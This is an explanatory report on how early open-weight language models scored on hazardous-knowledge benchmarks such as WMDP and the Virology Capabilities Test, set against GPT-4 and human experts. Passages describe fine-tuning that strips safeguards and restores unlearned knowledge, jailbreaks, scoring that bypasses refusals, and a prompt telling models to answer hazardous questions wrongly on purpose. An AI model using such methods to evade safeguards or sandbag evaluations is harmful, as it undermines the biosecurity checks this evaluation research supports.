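# Hazardous-knowledge test scores of early open-weight language models as evidence of weapons uplift

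## What is a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, and why use one to judge weapons risk?

A hazardous-knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions on subjects relevant to making a weapon, such as virology, toxic chemistry or the exploitation of software flaws. Researchers give the questions to a language model, and a program calculates the percentage it answers correctly. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released it with its partners in March 2024.

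The WMDP benchmark grew out of the policy question of whether AI could help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. A White House executive order called for an investigation into this in October 2023, when AI companies and government institutes were already designing tests for it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that outside researchers could not build on those tests because they were private and each covered only a few routes to harm, so they released a public one. In the same months, several companies were publishing large language models for anyone to download, and outsiders could use the public test to compare them. A high score does not by itself show that a model brings its user closer to a weapon, and most of the evidence on whether it does comes from biology.

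### Open-weight and closed models

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service.

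The difference matters for misuse because the developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once the weights are released. Users can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on text they choose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this kind of access allows people to remove many safeguards. The knowledge contained in an open-weight model, which a knowledge test aims to measure, therefore matters more than whether the model refuses harmful requests on the day of release.

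The models at issue here appeared between July 2023 and January 2025.

| Model | Developer | Release | Size in billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | November 2023 | 34 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | December 2023 | 47, of which about 13 active |
| Qwen1.5 | Alibaba | February 2024 | 0.5 to 72, later 110 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 8 and 70 |
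| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 236, of which 21 active |
| Qwen2 | Alibaba | June 2024 | 0.5 to 72 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 0.5 to 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671, of which 37 active |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671, of which 37 active |

Models with an "active" figure in the table are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to produce each piece of text, so a large model needs only as much computation as a smaller one. Size also determines whether people can run a model at home. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card, while Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes and needs a server with many specialised chips.

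DeepSeek-R1 falls at the edge of the period. Its developer trained it to reason at length in writing before answering, which the other models in the table do only briefly or when a user asks. Tests that take a model's immediate answer prevent it from using this reasoning, which is its main strength.

Li and colleagues themselves tested the chat versions of two models from the table, Mixtral 8x7B and Yi-34B, along with Zephyr-7B, a chat model that another team had made from Mistral AI's 7-billion-parameter model. They chose these as three of the best open models for their sizes and used OpenAI's closed GPT-4 as an upper bound.

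### Uplift, and why researchers seldom measure it directly

The relevant measure of weapons risk is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources, usually the internet. A model that reproduces a textbook page therefore gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and set both the same task. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. If a share p₁ of the model group and a share p₀ of the internet-only group succeed, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. Some people prefer the ratio p₁/p₀, which can give a very different impression. For example, a rise from 1% to 3% is an increase of two percentage points, but it is also a tripling.

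Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI institute reserves the term for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it in much the same way as the UK institute but does not define a method. OpenAI has rarely used the word, and when it has, it meant a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

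The uplift from a single model also depends on who uses it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but still lacks the expertise and practical capacity to carry out the work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to put the same information to practical use. A state programme may gain little relative to its high starting level, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced facilities are available to use it.

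Researchers cannot legally measure weapons risk directly by asking volunteers to make a biological weapon and counting how many succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who run or publish a study of AI assistance in weapons development may inadvertently violate national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks as stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical, and have to argue that success at these tasks carries over to weapons development. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially on state actors, and developers withhold some results because the details could help an attacker.

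The same report also describes comprehensive studies of this kind as rare and costly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports few public, systematic attempts in working laboratories, and its own trial was too small to yield statistically significant results. According to RAND, as cited in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the main difficulties are recruiting participants, making the task realistic, and getting enough statistical power, which is the chance that a trial detects a real effect.

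A trial needs many participants to have adequate statistical power. Suppose that 10% of people succeed with the internet alone and that the model doubles this to 20%. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level of 0.05. At the stricter level of 0.005, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for novel claims, it needs about 330 in each group. Few laboratories can host 660 beginners. The developer may also update the model partway through the trial, and members of the internet-only group may secretly use a chatbot. By the time the results appear, a newer model is on sale.

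A benchmark serves as a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a difficult or dangerous one. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, but that was a one-off expense. Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model can score the model on it with free software, without volunteers, a laboratory or a pathogen, and every model gets the same questions. However, a benchmark only compares a model's outputs with an answer key. No person takes part, so it cannot by itself measure the difference between p₁ and p₀.

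One might also object that would-be attackers are limited by access to materials and equipment, not by knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease those constraints, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person work around them. They add that knowledge of more harmful agents raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain. These arguments give reasons to care about knowledge but do not establish how much risk a given amount of it adds.

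### How the WMDP questions came about

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI brought together academics, technical consultants and industry partners to write the questions. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the test, lists 4,157 questions, while the version that Li and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 has 3,668. Of these, 1,273 concern biology (the part known as WMDP-Bio), 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Scores from the first weeks may therefore be based on a different set of questions from later scores.

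The writers began with threat models, which describe how an attack would proceed stage by stage. For biology, they used an existing scheme that runs from the idea, through a loop of designing, building, testing and learning, to release. They then looked for areas of dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, that correspond to those stages. Questions on the history of biological weapons and on published research into enhanced pathogens cover the idea stage. Questions on methods for reconstructing viruses and on access to materials cover building, and questions on laboratory measurements cover testing. For release, the writers relied mostly on the historical questions and deliberately added none on pandemic agents, so coverage is thinnest where public questions would be most dangerous.

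The cybersecurity part covers the stages of an attack: reconnaissance, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control of the machine. About 1,240 of its 1,987 questions are about finding and exploiting flaws, which the writers thought was often the hardest stage, and 20 are about reconnaissance. The chemistry part covers procurement, synthesis, purification, transport and deployment, but some of its categories have fewer than 25 questions, too few for a meaningful score of their own.

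A public list of truly dangerous facts would itself help an attacker, so the writers aimed to one side of them. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general science that a model ought to keep, an intermediate band of specialist knowledge, and outright instructions for a weapon. WMDP samples the intermediate band. Its questions stand in one of three relations to the dangerous material:

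- A precursor is knowledge that someone would need earlier on the way. Research on enhancing known pathogens, for instance, comes before the development of new ones.
- A neighbour lies close to the dangerous material within the same topic. In chemistry, where one topic can hold both harmless and very hazardous questions, the writers collected items near the boundary.
- A component is one part of a larger whole. A cyberweapon needs a way in, a trigger and a payload, and a question can deal with one of these without describing the weapon.

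At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. In a separate sensitivity review, domain experts flagged any question that seemed to reveal too much, and the team dropped it immediately. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for the same problem, and lawyers then assessed the whole set against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private set for checking the benchmark.

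All this makes WMDP safe to publish, but it also limits what a score can show, because the test contains none of the knowledge that worries people most. To treat a high score as evidence of weapons risk, a reader has to assume that a model that knows the intermediate material well also knows the more dangerous material well.

### The second purpose: removing knowledge from models

Li and colleagues designed WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning, a family of methods that try to delete specific knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. A model without the hazardous knowledge could not reveal it even after a successful jailbreak.

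Their own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), replaced the method in the original announcement. It works on a model's activations, the internal numbers that arise as the model reads a text. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term is the average squared distance, over hazardous text, between the model's activations and a large vector in a fixed random direction. Reducing it scrambles the model's processing of that text. The second term is the average squared distance, over ordinary text from Wikipedia, between the altered model's activations and the original model's. Reducing it preserves general ability. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. A successful method lowers the WMDP score towards chance while leaving scores on general tests unchanged.

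Because researchers would use the test to decide what to delete from a model, its writers concentrated on offensive knowledge and mostly left out defensive subjects such as laboratory safety, which a model should retain. They also had closed models in mind, whose developers can apply unlearning just before deployment. The paper concedes that a malicious user can trivially restore the deleted information to a model with public weights. People who cite WMDP scores as evidence about open-weight models are therefore using the test somewhat outside its intended setting.

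### From a question to a score

The original scoring procedure is short, and its details matter for what the number means.

1. The software builds a prompt. A line announces multiple-choice questions on the subject; the question follows, then four options marked A to D, and finally the word "Answer" with a colon. The prompt is zero-shot, which means that it contains no worked examples.
2. The model reads the prompt and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), a number called a logit, which expresses how strongly the model favours that token as the next one. A higher logit means a higher probability.
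3. The software looks at four of those numbers only, the logits for A, B, C and D, and records the letter with the highest as the model's answer.
4. It compares this letter with the key. Accuracy is the number of correct letters divided by the number of questions.

Random guessing gets about 25% on a four-choice test, so the scale effectively starts there. If a model has the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (a − 0.25)/0.75. An accuracy of 70% then corresponds to having 60% of the answers, and an accuracy of 40% to having only 20%. The formula is rough, because partial knowledge often allows a test-taker to rule out one or two options.

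Small differences in score can also be due to chance. A score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points either way on the 1,273 biology questions, and about 4.5 points on the 408 chemistry questions. Two models a point apart on WMDP-Bio are therefore level for practical purposes.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's score, so Li and colleagues ran the open models through a standard free program, the lm-evaluation-harness, and tested GPT-4 by hand with the same template. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, part of a library of evaluation code on the UK government's pages, instead prompts the model to write a reply in a set format ending in a letter, then computes the share of correct answers. To score well, the model must cooperate and follow the format. Two published WMDP scores for the same unchanged model can therefore differ.

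The two procedures differ most in how they handle refusals. A chat model refuses by writing an apology instead of an answer, but under the original procedure it writes nothing. The software compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the start of its reply, and records the most likely letter. Suppose the model gives 90% to the first word of an apology, 4% to B and 1% to each of the other letters. In conversation it would almost certainly refuse, but the software records B, so every question gets an answer. The exam format probably also makes refusal less likely, since a multiple-choice question looks little like a request for instructions. Refusal training could still change the order of the four letters, so it is safer to say that the procedure bypasses most refusals than all of them. In the written-answer version, the model can refuse, and a refusal earns no mark.

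Ignoring refusals is reasonable when testing an open-weight model, because users can easily train them away. But it makes the score a poor guide to what an ordinary user of a closed service would get, since the service's refusals and filters stay in place.

### What a low score and a high score can tell

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. A model with a high score is "not necessarily unsafe", since it may be unable to combine what it has learned into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. They add that multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model would give someone planning an attack helpful and timely information.

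A low score on such a test is stronger evidence that a model is harmless than a high score is that it is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten would give a novice real help, that 95% of those models score high on the test, and that 60% of the harmless ones also score high because they were trained on the same textbooks. A high score then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 15%, while a low score cuts it to little more than 1%. As more harmless models score high, a high score becomes even weaker evidence of danger.

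Even the reassuring half of the claim depends on two assumptions. The first is that the questions cover the knowledge an attacker would need, although the writers deliberately left out the most sensitive part. The second is that the logits reveal what knowledge the model contains. Li and colleagues tested this after unlearning by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to look for knowledge that might not appear in the answers, and they found almost none.

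Open weights add a further difficulty, because a user can change the model after the test. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral AI's 7-billion-parameter model and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. A low score for an open-weight model thus applies only to the version its developer published, and a user with suitable text and some computing power can raise the score.

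## How did early open-weight models score on WMDP beside closed models?

The best open-weight models of spring 2024 scored about as high on WMDP as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released thirteen months earlier. Older and smaller open models scored much lower. The smallest Llama 2, for example, answered 55% of the biology questions correctly, while GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 released in April 2024 each answered about 80% correctly.

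Most of the scores for open models come from research on unlearning, because showing that a method removes knowledge requires testing the unmodified model first. Li and colleagues scored Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and GPT-4 when they announced the benchmark. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for 78 general-purpose models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters and 22 models that specialise in biology, chemistry or programming.

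The table gives the percentage of correct answers; random guessing would score about 25%. All the open models with scores are chat versions. "Letter probability" means the software took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer.

| Model | Released | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | WMDP version | Scoring | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 81.6 | 59.7 | 51.8 | 4,157 questions | same prompt, by hand | Li and colleagues |
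| Zephyr-7B | October 2023 | 65.5 | 44.2 | 42.9 | 4,157 questions | letter probability | Li and colleagues |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 76.3 | 54.4 | 45.8 | 4,157 questions | letter probability | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | not found | not found | not found | 3,668 questions | not found | not found |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 35.1 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
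| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 63.6 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 66.7 | 44.9 | 41.3 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B | October 2023 | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 74.0 | 56.9 | 49.7 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
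| DeepSeek LLM 67B | November 2023 | 72.0 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5 7B | February 2024 | 62.1 | 44.4 | 42.3 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5 72B | February 2024 | 77.1 | 56.9 | 50.9 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
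| Qwen1.5 110B | April 2024 | 78.3 | 58.3 | 54.6 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 77.3 | 56.6 | 52.6 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 80.0 | 62.3 | 53.9 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
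| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 76.5 | 57.4 | 48.9 | 3,668 (inferred) | letter probability | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, all sizes | July 2024 | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| Qwen2.5, all sizes | September 2024 | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | December 2024, January 2025 | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |

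The newest models that Liu and colleagues tested date from May 2024, so their results do not cover the last three rows. Someone may still have run the test for entries marked "Not found". GPT-4 is the only closed model in the table, and no score was found for its rivals of early 2024, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

### How large was the gap to GPT-4?

The top three rows allow the fairest comparison because one team gave all three models the same questions. Corrected for guessing, the biology scores become (65.5 − 25) / 75 = 54% for Zephyr-7B, 68% for Yi-34B and 75% for GPT-4. The models' corrected scores are much lower in chemistry and cybersecurity. GPT-4 gets 46% and 36%, and Zephyr-7B gets 26% and 24%.

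The correction assumes that a model with no usable knowledge scores 25%, and experiments by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. Their unlearning method scrambles the numerical form of a question before the model processes it, so the model cannot use the content. With this method applied, the average score across the 78 general-purpose models fell to 25.0% in biology, 24.7% in chemistry and 25.2% in cybersecurity. Individual models' chemistry scores ranged from 21.5% to 27.7%, so a chemistry score of 27% is not evidence of knowledge.

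Chance also affects the comparison between two models. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the test had used a different set of similar questions. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The longer version of WMDP has 1,520 biology questions, so GPT-4's standard error is √(0.816 × 0.184 / 1,520), or about 1.0 percentage point, and Yi-34B's is 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.0² + 1.1²), or about 1.5 points.

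GPT-4's 5.3-point lead in biology is about three and a half times that error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lead is still small, at about 80 questions out of 1,520. GPT-4's lead over Zephyr-7B is three times as large, at 16.1 points.

GPT-4 also leads Yi-34B by 5.3 points in chemistry, but the evidence for this lead is much weaker because the chemistry part has only 412 questions. The standard error of the difference rises to 3.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 12 points, so the two models could be level. GPT-4's 6.0-point lead in cybersecurity is clear because that part has 2,225 questions.

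Every model in the table scores highest in biology, but this does not mean that the models were more dangerous there, because the three parts contain different questions and share no common scale of difficulty. Many of the cybersecurity questions also require more than recall. Of the 2,225 in the longer version, 1,090 require examining assembly code (the low-level instructions a processor executes), functions in a program or captured network packets. A human would work through such a question on paper, but the scoring procedure takes the first letter the model gives as its answer.

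### Why scores from the two versions do not mix

Between WMDP's announcement and its conference paper, the biology section shrank by 247 questions (16%) and the cybersecurity section by 238 (11%), while the chemistry section only went from 412 to 408. The shorter version became the standard one, and *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, still uses it.

Both teams reported scores for Zephyr-7B, and comparing its chemistry results directly could wrongly suggest that the model had improved. Its score in the announcement was 44.2%, which corresponds to 182 correct answers out of 412. Its score in the later paper was 48.3%, or 197 out of 408. The model was unchanged, and dropping four questions cannot add 15 correct answers, so something else must have changed too, such as the wording of some questions, the answer key, the prompt or the software.

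Judging by their percentages, Liu and colleagues appear to have used the version of WMDP with 408 chemistry questions. They report 56.9% in chemistry for Yi-34B, which matches 232 correct answers out of 408 but no whole number out of 412. However, the WMDP questions they used to train and test a filter total 3,968, which matches neither version, so the table marks the version as inferred.

### What else moves a score while the knowledge stays the same

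The wording of the prompt can change a score substantially. As a simple baseline for unlearning, Liu and colleagues added an instruction telling each model not to answer questions correctly in the hazardous subjects. This left the weights, and therefore the knowledge, unchanged, but Yi-34B's biology score fell from 74.0% to 43.0% and Mixtral 8x7B's from 71.8% to 46.4%. Qwen1.5 7B's score fell to 27.2%, about the level of guessing. Llama 3 70B lost only 2.4 points, and one version of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium gained 2.2.

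No honest evaluator would use such an instruction, and ordinary changes of wording have much smaller effects. But the experiment shows that a WMDP score measures the answers a model gives under a particular prompt, which can greatly understate its knowledge. It also shows that a prompt can affect some models more than others, so changing it can alter their ranking.

Chat training also has a large effect on scores. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Different teams can do this second step differently with the same base model. Liu and colleagues tested four chat models built on Google's Gemma 7B, which scored 56.1%, 60.3%, 66.4% and 69.0% in biology. Google's original chat version scored lowest, and a version by another team scored highest. The 12.9-point spread is more than twice the gap between Yi-34B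 and GPT-4.

The spread between versions of the same model seems to be smaller for larger models. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 72.9% in biology, while OpenBioLLM, a version with extra training on medicine and the life sciences, scored 69.0%, and another developer's version scored 66.8%. The corresponding scores at 70 billion parameters were 80.0%, 79.2% and 77.1%. OpenBioLLM might have been expected to come first at both sizes because of its extra training. That training may have focused on clinical subjects that WMDP does not cover, or the model may have lost more from changes to the chat training than it gained.

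Google's first chat version of Gemma 7B scored about 13 points lower than another team's chat version of the same base model, so judging the model by Google's version would have underestimated it. The other team may have added some of the knowledge behind this difference, but chat training uses little text compared with the original training, so most of it was probably already in the base model. The table includes no base models, so it doesn't show how they compare with their chat versions.

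The third influence is how the evaluator collects answers. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of Meta's coding model CWM, records how often models refused to answer WMDP questions, which suggests that the models wrote out their answers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused about eight biology questions (0.6%) and seven chemistry questions (1.7%). The other three models refused none. Even if every refusal counted as a wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b would lose less than two points on either subject.

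Letting a model write out its answer can also raise its score, because the model can reason before it chooses. The assessment ran gpt-oss-120b at its "high" reasoning setting, which would have had no effect if the test had only compared the probabilities of the answer letters. Interpreting a WMDP score for DeepSeek-R1 therefore requires knowing how the evaluator obtained it.

Liu and colleagues report different scores for Yi-34B in two places in the same paper. Its scores are 76.2% in biology and 56.9% in cybersecurity in the main results table, but 74.0% and 49.7% in the full list. The chemistry score is 56.9% in both places, so the cybersecurity figure in the main table looks like a copying error. The 2.2-point difference in biology has no obvious explanation. The table above uses the full list so that all the models' scores come from the same set of results.

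Differences of two or three points between models deserve little weight, even when the standard error is only about one point. The standard error accounts for chance in which questions the writers chose, but not for the effects of prompts, chat training and scoring.

### How scores rose with size and release date

Larger models in the same family score higher, but the gains shrink as size increases. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in eight main sizes at about the same time, which makes it a good test of size alone. Its biology scores rise from 43.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 59.1% at 4 billion, 68.7% at 14 billion, 76.2% at 32 billion and 78.3% at 110 billion, the largest size. More than tripling the size from 32 billion to 110 billion added 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

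The smallest Qwen1.5 scored 27.7% in chemistry, no better than models without access to the question, but well above chance in biology. Very small models had evidently learned some of the biology that WMDP tests, perhaps because ordinary text contains more of it than of the chemistry.

Release date mattered as much as size. Llama 3 70B came out nine months after Llama 2 70B and has the same number of parameters, but it scored 13.3 points higher in biology, 17.4 in chemistry and 12.6 in cybersecurity. After correction for chance, the biology score was 73%, up from 56% for Llama 2 70B. These differences are far larger than the standard errors and, for 70B models, larger than the spread between chat versions.

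Small models improved even faster. Llama 2 7B scored 55.0% in biology in July 2023, and Llama 3 8B scored 72.9% the following April. That was 6.2 points higher than the largest Llama 2, the 70B model, with about a ninth of the parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with only 3.8 billion parameters, scored 67.8%, about level with Llama 2 70B.

This matters for access, because within nine months a level of WMDP performance that had required a server became available on a home computer.

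By May 2024, the largest models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI and DeepSeek all scored between 76.5% and 80.0% in biology. Llama 3 70B scored highest, but its lead is less informative than the fact that four companies in three countries had come within 3.5 points of one another.

### How long did open models take to reach GPT-4?

Among open models tested on the same questions as GPT-4, Yi-34B came closest to it. Yi-34B was released eight months after GPT-4 and scored 5.3 points lower in biology. Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, is the first model in the table to reach about 80%, but its score comes from the shorter version of the test, so comparing it with GPT-4 requires an estimate of GPT-4's score on that version.

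Both teams tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, so those models' scores allow a rough conversion between the two versions of the test. In biology, they scored 1.3 and 2.3 points lower on the shorter version. If GPT-4's score dropped by a similar amount, it would fall between 79.3% and 80.3%, and Llama 3 70B scored 80.0%. The same method puts GPT-4 between 62.2% and 63.8% in chemistry, where Llama 3 70B scored 62.3%, and between 52.0% and 55.7% in cybersecurity, where Llama 3 70B scored 53.9%.

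Two models are too few for a reliable conversion, and the changes between the versions might have affected GPT-4's scores differently. Still, the estimates for all three subjects show Llama 3 70B roughly level with GPT-4, and a lead of more than a few points in either direction is unlikely. The delay was therefore about thirteen months from GPT-4's first release. OpenAI updated GPT-4 during that time, and if Li and colleagues tested a later version, the delay from that version's release was shorter.

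Matching GPT-4 also did not necessarily mean matching the best closed model, because several companies had released newer closed models by April 2024. The table lacks their WMDP scores, so it cannot show how far ahead they were. It does show that anyone who regarded GPT-4's score as a warning sign in March 2023 had about a year before an open-weight model, which no developer could withdraw, reached a similar score.

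### How close is WMDP to saturation?

GPT-4 already scored 81.6% on the biology part of WMDP when the test appeared. That left little room for progress before the test became saturated, meaning that the best models would score too high for it to distinguish between them. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores, with 95% confidence intervals, for four newer open-weight models on the biology and chemistry parts of the shorter version.

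| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |
| CWM | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 |

In biology, the top two models are 0.1 points apart, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The best Llama score rose 13.3 points in the nine months between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but only 6.4 points in the year between Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. The second figure is approximate because the scores for Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick come from different teams, which probably used different scoring methods. At 86.4%, Llama 4 Maverick still gets about 170 biology questions wrong. If some of those have ambiguous or mistaken answer keys, as large question sets often do, the highest achievable score is below 100%.

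Chemistry scores have more room to rise. Llama 4 Maverick scored 14.2 points higher in chemistry than Llama 3 70B, and its 10.6-point lead over Qwen3-Coder is well beyond what chance would explain. The assessment's WMDP results cover only biology and chemistry, so they include no cybersecurity score to compare with the best early model's 54.6%.

CWM, a newer model that Meta built for programming, scored slightly lower in biology than Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model from the spring of 2024. A recent release date alone therefore doesn't indicate a high WMDP score.

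We found no WMDP score in a closed developer's own model card, so the evidence for saturation comes from open-weight models. The strongest closed models of 2026 probably score at least as high in biology as Llama 4 Maverick, but a score in the high 80s would barely distinguish them from it. Models from 2023 already scored above 80% on WMDP, so the test cannot measure how much more help a much stronger successor could give.

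## How did they compare with human experts on laboratory troubleshooting?

By one measure, open-weight models overtook human experts in the summer of 2023. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers article co-written by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gives the experts' score on WMDP as 60%, apparently for the biology part. Llama 2 13B, released that July, scored 63.6%. Such a small model was unlikely to be able to do a biologist's job. It probably scored higher because WMDP tests textbook knowledge, which models learn easily and specialists partly forget.

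Tests of laboratory troubleshooting are closer to experts' daily work. Most early open models have no published scores on these tests, but the available evidence suggests that they performed worse than the experts until about the end of 2024.

An expert baseline is the score human specialists get on the same questions as the model under stated conditions. It depends on who the specialists are, how much time they have, what they can look up, which questions they receive and how strictly their answers are marked. A model can therefore beat the experts on one test and score far below them on another that covers similar material.

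### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the source of most claims that AI outperforms virologists. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025 with researchers from MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. They designed it to measure tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people seldom write down and usually learn from colleagues. As Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, a typical question describes an experiment's setup and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause.

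According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited virologists to write the questions, many of them through a virology conference. Each needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. AI Frontiers gives the number of virologists as 57, perhaps because some contributors' questions were removed in review.

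The VCT's questions cover virology methods with both beneficial and harmful uses. The team left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous, so the VCT, like WMDP, does not test the most dangerous material.

The VCT's answer format is much stricter than WMDP's. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used the VCT alongside several similar tests. Each question on these tests comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones, with no partial credit. Random guessing on each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right about 0.1%, compared with 25% on WMDP. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that this format is also harder for models than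 writing a free answer or choosing a single option.

For the human baseline, virologists answered questions in the areas they said they knew best, excluding any they had helped to write or review. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet or any other resource except language models and colleagues. They scored 22.1% on average.

Several closed models scored higher. OpenAI's o3, released the same month as the test, reached 43.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 37.6%. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, and the October version scored 33.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that all but one of the frontier models tested beat the expert average.

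These averages are not quite comparable, because the models answered the whole test while each expert answered only questions in their own speciality. SecureBio therefore also compared each expert with the models on that expert's questions alone, and o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. AI Frontiers gives lower figures for older models: 53% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 67% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to SecureBio, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median expert. Google released it in February 2024, two months before Llama 3.

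### What did the early open models score?

We found no Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) score for any Llama, Mixtral or Qwen model released before 2025. The test appeared after these models, when evaluators had newer ones to try. Most of the early models also could not have taken the full test, because 69% of its questions include an image and Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and the early DeepSeek language models read only text. We also found no VCT scores for Meta's and Alibaba's separate open models that accept images, such as Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2-VL.

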